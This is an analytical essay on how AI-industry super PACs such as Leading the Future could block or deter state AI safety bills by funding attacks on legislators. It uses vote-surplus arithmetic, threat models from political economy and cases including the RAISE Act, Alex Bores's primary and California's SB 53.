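If a California bill passed 50 to 30 in the Assembly and 26 to 14 in the Senate, an attacker could have blocked it by replacing ten supporters in the Assembly or six in the Senate before the vote. At $4 million per Assembly seat and $8 million per Senate seat, the Assembly route would have been cheaper, at $40 million. Repealing the bill would require replacing 11 Assembly members and seven senators, at a cost of $100 million, and a governor willing to sign the repeal. An attacker who couldn't justify the campaign to block the bill is unlikely to justify one to repeal it.

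Spending after the vote may still serve other purposes. The legislature may consider a stronger bill or amendments to the existing law, and each has its own surplus. An attacker may also target one sponsor as a warning to others, which doesn't require k + 1 seats.

### What else the money could do

An attacker with $50 million can also spend it on lobbying, ballot measures, lawsuits or Congress. Breaking even on a state bill is then not good enough. If another use of the money would return $2 for every dollar, the state campaign must do at least as well, and the formula becomes

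k + 1 > pV/(2c).

If the attacker can get twice the return by spending its money elsewhere, half as many seats are worth replacing. For example, if p is 0.25, V is $40 million and each seat costs $1 million, the attacker would replace up to ten supporters if it had no better use for its money, but only up to five if it could double the money elsewhere.

The main alternative use of AI companies' political money is probably lobbying for a federal law that overrides state rules. As an invented example, suppose such a law is worth $500 million to a group of companies, and spending $30 million on Congress raises its chance of passing by 20 percentage points. That spending returns $100 million, or more than $3 per dollar, which would probably beat spending on one state's legislature, even against a bill with a small surplus of supporters. If the same $30 million raises the chance by only 2 points,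 it returns $10 million, and the state campaign becomes much more attractive. The example suggests why the danger to state legislators can change with the prospects for a federal override, even when nothing changes in the states.

A company also benefits from friendly legislators' votes on other bills, which raises the number of supporters needed to make an attack too expensive. A member who serves for 12 years may vote on dozens of bills about AI, data centers, privacy and taxes. If a company values those other votes at $2 million per friendly member, and a replacement costs $4 million on average, defeating the AI safety bill has to be worth only the remaining $2 million per seat. That doubles the break-even number of seats. If the other votes are worth more than $4 million, the company will contest the seat however many supporters the bill has. The spending by California Leads and Grow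 California on moderate Democrats may be closer to this case than to an attack on any particular bill.

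## Who was attacked after the votes in New York and California

The New York State Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 votes to 1. Undoing that majority would have cost about $78 million at the Texas voucher campaign's price of about $2.9 million per replaced legislator. Leading the Future instead spent $8.16 million opposing Alex Bores, the Assembly member who wrote the bill. It spent most of that money after the bill had become law.

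### The roll calls

The table shows how far the votes for each bill exceeded a majority of all elected members. It includes two bills that failed: one was vetoed, and the other never got a vote in the second chamber.

| Bill | Chamber | Votes for and against | Needed | Surplus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 2025 | New York Senate | 58–1 | 32 | 26 | Signed after a rewrite |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | New York Assembly | About 120 in favor | 76 | About 44 | Signed after a rewrite |
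| SB 53, 2025 | California Assembly | 59–7 | 41 | 18 | Signed |
| SB 53, 2025 | California Senate, final vote | 29–8 | 21 | 8 | Signed |
| SB 1047, 2024 | California Assembly | 49–15 | 41 | 8 | Vetoed |
| S 1169, 2025–26 | New York Senate | 51 in favor | 32 | 19 | No Assembly floor vote |

The RAISE Act's Senate count comes from the official transcript, the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025). The SB 53 counts come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the SB 1047 count comes from a press release by Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Wiener wrote both California bills. FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems* (2025) lists the Senate supporters of S 1169, which concerns discrimination by AI systems rather than catastrophic risk.

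These surpluses probably overstate how firm the support was. The New York Senate passed the RAISE Act without debate, and only its Senate author, Andrew Gounardes, explained his vote. The three bills just before it, all about property tax exemptions in Nassau County, also passed by 58 to 1. Legislative leaders rarely call a vote they might lose, so lopsided results are common and are weak evidence that members would keep supporting a bill under pressure.

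The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an official analysis from the day of the Assembly vote on SB 53, put the count at 45 to 7 and noted that the roll call was not yet available. The final record has the same seven votes against but 14 more in favor. These 14 members probably added their votes after the roll call, which the Assembly allows if the result doesn't change. If so, the bill had only four more votes than it needed when it passed. Some of the 14 may have missed the roll call because they were out of the room.

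A bill's surplus also depends on its provisions. The California Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May, with all ten Republicans in favor. Wiener then added the duty to publish safety plans, and the final vote in September was 29 to 8. The surplus fell from 16 to eight, though no senator had lost an election. Only three senators had not voted in May, so at least five of the eight opponents had switched.

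The RAISE Act's sponsors gave up more before the vote. Their original bill required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but the version that passed did neither, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. A bill that kept those provisions might have passed by a smaller margin.

### Which supporters drew industry money

Neither Gounardes nor Wiener seems to have faced anything like the attack on Bores. Jenkins's August survey of AI money in the midterms names Bores as a target but does not mention the other two. New York elects its state senators every two years, so Gounardes's seat was on the ballot in 2026, but the state is not among the eight that received most of the AI money spent on state races. Wiener had entered the race for the San Francisco House seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up, but California is not on Jenkins's list of states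 with some of the biggest AI spending on congressional races. Smaller sums could be missing from these lists.

Voting for the RAISE Act, or even sponsoring it, was therefore not enough to provoke a large attack. The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* lists 17 co-sponsors. The first, Micah Lasher, beat Bores, the bill's author, in the congressional primary, helped by Leading the Future's ads against Bores.

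In California, the industry spent money on races for seats that supporters of SB 53 were leaving. Sharon Quirk-Silva (District 67) and Damon Connolly (District 12) voted for the bill in the Assembly (FastDemocracy, 2025), and technology donors spent heavily on possible successors in both districts. Aisha Wahab, who held Senate District 10, had voted for the May version of the bill.

The donors seem to have been looking for generally friendly legislators rather than punishing people for voting for SB 53. Nearly every Assembly Democrat voted for the bill, so almost any open Democratic seat would have belonged to a supporter. No Assembly Democrat who voted for it and ran for reelection lost in 2026. California Leads also backed Tony Strickland, a Republican senator who had voted for the May version.

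### What an attack on an author can achieve

Bores was giving up his Assembly seat to run for Congress, so the Assembly would lose his vote whether he won or lost. Beating him also could not have stopped the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul had signed six months before the primary. A large surplus of votes protects a bill against reversed votes, but Leading the Future could gain from attacking Bores in other ways.

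One aim was to keep Bores out of Congress. He had worked in the software industry and had already gotten an AI bill through a legislature, so he would have been better prepared than most new members to write a federal law stricter than the one the network wanted. Lasher may vote the same way Bores would have on such a law, but he wouldn't necessarily write one.

The network may also have wanted to warn other legislators. It announced its opposition to Bores in November 2025, after the legislature had passed the bill but before Hochul had acted. Open States' *S 6953* (2025) shows that both chambers passed it on June 12 and it reached the governor on December 9. In the meantime, Bores was one of the people who could negotiate its final wording, and legislators in other states were deciding which AI bills to introduce in 2026.

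A warning can be added to the earlier break-even formula. Let D be the value to the attacker of the caution that one successful attack creates among other legislators. As before, c is the cost of the attack and p is how much it raises the target's chance of losing. If the attacker gains nothing else, attacking one author pays on average when

pD > c.

The surplus does not appear because the attacker is not trying to change the vote on the bill. With c at $8.16 million and p at 0.25, D has to exceed $32.6 million. If a light federal law is worth $500 million to the industry, as in the invented example above, the warning would have to raise the chance of getting one by about 6.5 percentage points. That is a large effect for one House primary, but it would be more plausible if legislators in many states took notice.

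The formula may still overstate how large D must be, because other legislators cannot observe p. They know only that the industry attacked someone and that he lost. Suppose a bill's author has a 70 percent chance of losing without the attack and an 80 percent chance with it, and that the attack costs $8 million. The attack raises his chance of losing by 10 points, so D would have to exceed $80 million. But if other legislators blame the attack for any defeat, it serves as a warning 80 percent of the time, and D has to exceed only $10 million.

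An attacker that wants to frighten others therefore has a reason to choose a candidate who will probably lose anyway. Bores may have looked like such a target at first, since he was reportedly polling in the single digits before the attack.

Legislators would probably learn less from a second successful attack than from the first, so D should fall with repetition. This could explain why a group would make one expensive, public attack instead of spreading the same money over ten bill authors.

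Attacking one legislator may not deter others. During Bores's primary campaign, the Assembly unanimously passed another of his AI bills, which restricts chatbots for minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Attacks may also backfire. The one on Bores helped bring him national attention and about $19 million in outside support.

### Threats that are never carried out

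An attacker has no reason to carry out a threat that has worked. In *Capture by Threat* (2003), Ernesto Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella model a policymaker who wants to be reelected and would normally choose good policies to please voters. An interest group can harass the policymaker for choosing a policy the group dislikes. If the harassment would hurt enough, the policymaker gives in without taking a bribe.

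*Plata o Plomo?* ("silver or lead", 2006), which they later wrote with Pedro Dal Bó, studies groups that can both pay and punish. A threat lowers the payment a group has to offer. If an official would want $100,000 to change a decision, and a threatened punishment would hurt as much as losing $60,000, just over $40,000 is enough. Threats also make public office less attractive, so fewer capable people seek it. By that logic, an attack on one bill's author could reduce the number of future authors even if no current legislator changes a vote.

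Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan (2013) apply the idea to campaign money in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*. In their model, a group can promise to help a candidate if she supports its position and threaten to help her opponent if she doesn't. Suppose a group offers a legislator $50,000 in friendly advertising if she opposes an AI safety bill, and threatens to spend $1 million on her opponent if she supports it. The difference to her is $1.05 million in campaign spending. If she opposes the bill, the group spends only $50,000, so campaign finance records would show less than 5 percent of the money that influenced her.

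This is one possible explanation for why interest groups spend so little on elections compared with what government decisions are worth to them, an old puzzle in political economy. The model also predicts that a group will give to only one side in a race and that narrow interests will mainly support likely winners. Chamon and Kaplan found both patterns in data on US House elections. Meta's small sums for eight safe Texas House incumbents fit the second pattern, but an ordinary attempt to win goodwill would also explain them.

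A legislator may doubt such a threat because punishing her after she has voted costs money and cannot change the vote. The group therefore has to punish someone occasionally if it wants others to believe the next threat. Sledge describes the crypto network Fairshake similarly, as a large war chest used to punish the industry's opponents and reward its allies. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies and their leaders are closely following that model and have given more than $180 million to political groups.

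The theory is hard to test because low spending fits two opposite explanations. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him this was because the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. But the groups would also have had less need to spend if the attack on Bores had already frightened legislators.

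State bills in 2027 should provide better evidence. If legislators fear an attack, those facing open or competitive primaries should become less willing to sponsor strong AI bills than colleagues in secure seats. There should be no such gap if the industry has simply retreated. One Republican has already resisted pressure from the White House. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, kept speaking out on AI safety after it pressed him to drop his AI transparency bill, and he won his 2026 primary for the state Senate, Axios reports.

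Legislators may also face threats from opponents of AI-backed candidates. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi 2026) reports that the super PAC began targeting candidates of both parties in competitive districts in October. If voting for or against an AI bill carries the same electoral risk, outside spending gives a legislator no reason to change their vote.

### Does a larger coalition protect each member?

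Some advocates of large majorities argue that an attacker with a fixed budget can pursue only a few people, so each additional supporter makes the others safer. If an attacker has $20 million and each contest costs $1.25 million, as in the Texas voucher campaign, it can contest 16 seats. If each contest raises a supporter's chance of losing by 44 percentage points, the attacker will replace seven supporters on average. The table shows the risk to each supporter in an 80-member Assembly if the attacker picks its targets at random.

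| Supporters | Chance of being attacked | Chance of losing because of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 39% | 17% |
| 59 | 27% | 12% |
| 80 | 20% | 9% |

Each supporter's risk is almost a third lower when a bill gets 59 votes, as SB 53 did, than when it gets a bare majority. If each contest cost $9.2 million, as District 67's did, the same budget would pay for only two, and each supporter in even a bare majority would face a risk of about 2 percent.

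This protection depends partly on what supporters expect of each other. Suppose each member would accept at most an added 10 percent risk of losing her seat to support the bill. She will vote yes if she expects at least 70 supporters. If she expects only 50, her added risk is 14 percent and she drops out, which raises the risk for everyone who stays. So the same 80 members could produce a large majority or none. A sponsor can improve the odds by getting many colleagues to commit publicly at the same time, so that nobody has to go first.

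The argument's weak point is its assumption that the attacker chooses targets at random. About 178 New York legislators voted for the RAISE Act. If Leading the Future had picked one of them at random, each would have faced a risk of about 0.6 percent. But Bores, who was the bill's author and was running in a crowded open primary, faced a much higher risk, and another 50 yes votes would not have lowered it.

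In theory, an attacker that can choose its targets can defeat a whole coalition with only enough money for two attacks. Suppose it publishes a ranked list of all the legislators and promises to attack the two highest-ranked members who vote yes. The first two are certain to be attacked if they support the bill, so they vote no. The third and fourth members then face the same choice, and so on down the list. If every legislator fears an attack more than she values the bill, they all vote no and the attacker spends nothing.

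In practice, a few members probably care about the bill more than that. They vote yes anyway and use up the attacker's budget, so everyone below them on the list is safe. Bores may have played this role in New York, because he kept supporting AI regulation while Leading the Future attacked him. An author who refuses to give in can protect the rest of the coalition this way until the attacker raises more money, but the other members cannot stop the attacks on him.

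### Authors, chairs, leaders and governors

The opposing view is that a few people decide what happens to a bill, so counting its supporters measures the wrong thing. The clearest evidence is S 1169. *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* reports that the bill passed the Senate on the same day as the RAISE Act, then went to the Assembly's Rules Committee and never reached the floor. The Senate sent it to the Assembly again in June 2026, and it again got no floor vote. Its 19 extra votes in the Senate made no difference because Assembly leaders did not call a vote.

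A governor's support doesn't always get a bill passed either. Jenkins reports that Florida's AI bill of rights did not pass in 2026, even though Governor Ron DeSantis championed it.

SB 53 passed through several small groups on its way to the governor. The seven-member Senate Appropriations Committee approved it 6 to 0, with one member not voting. The bill needed four votes there, so its surplus was two, compared with 16 in the full Senate a few days later. Three reversals in the committee could have stopped it. But legislative leaders can replace committee members, so an attacker who turned three of them might still lose if the leaders wanted the bill.

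Rebecca Bauer-Kahan also had influence because of the bill's timing. She chaired the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which took up the amended bill on September 11, 2025, according to its *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). She presented the bill on the Assembly floor the next day, and the Senate gave final approval on September 13, at the end of that year's session. A delay of a few days in her committee could have pushed the bill into 2026.

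The governors had the most influence. SB 1047 had eight more votes than it needed in the California Assembly, but five fewer than the 54 required to override Gavin Newsom's veto. New York's RAISE Act passed both chambers with enough votes to override a veto, but Kathy Hochul still rewrote most of it. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), her opening proposal replaced the bill with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53.

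In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to amend it afterward. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the governor negotiates these changes with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor. The legislators restored a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, where Governor Hochul had proposed 15 days, and won a new state office to oversee AI. They lost a ban on releasing unsafe models and a rule that would have covered companies based on their spending on computing power instead of their revenue.

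In his announcement of the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), Gounardes complained of millions of dollars in lobbying by large technology companies. The negotiations show why a bill's sponsor matters more than a single vote. A sponsor who feared an attack could have accepted Hochul's first offer without changing the recorded majority.

But bill authors and leaders also need votes. Bores and Wiener could not have negotiated with a governor over a bill that had not passed, and a large surplus of votes still helps protect a law from repeal. The surplus matters much less when a committee, a party leader or a governor is deciding whether a bill survives and what it requires.

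Bores gave up his Assembly seat to run in the New York primary, and Lasher is leaving the Assembly for Congress. Their departures reduce the RAISE Act's surplus in that chamber from about 44 to 42, which hardly matters for a vote on repeal. But the Assembly is losing the bill's author and its first co-sponsor in the same year, and someone else will have to write its next AI safety bill. Bores is still working on the issue. He told Fortune in September that the debate over AI policy was wide open, and *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) describes his effort to get Democrats to agree on a position.
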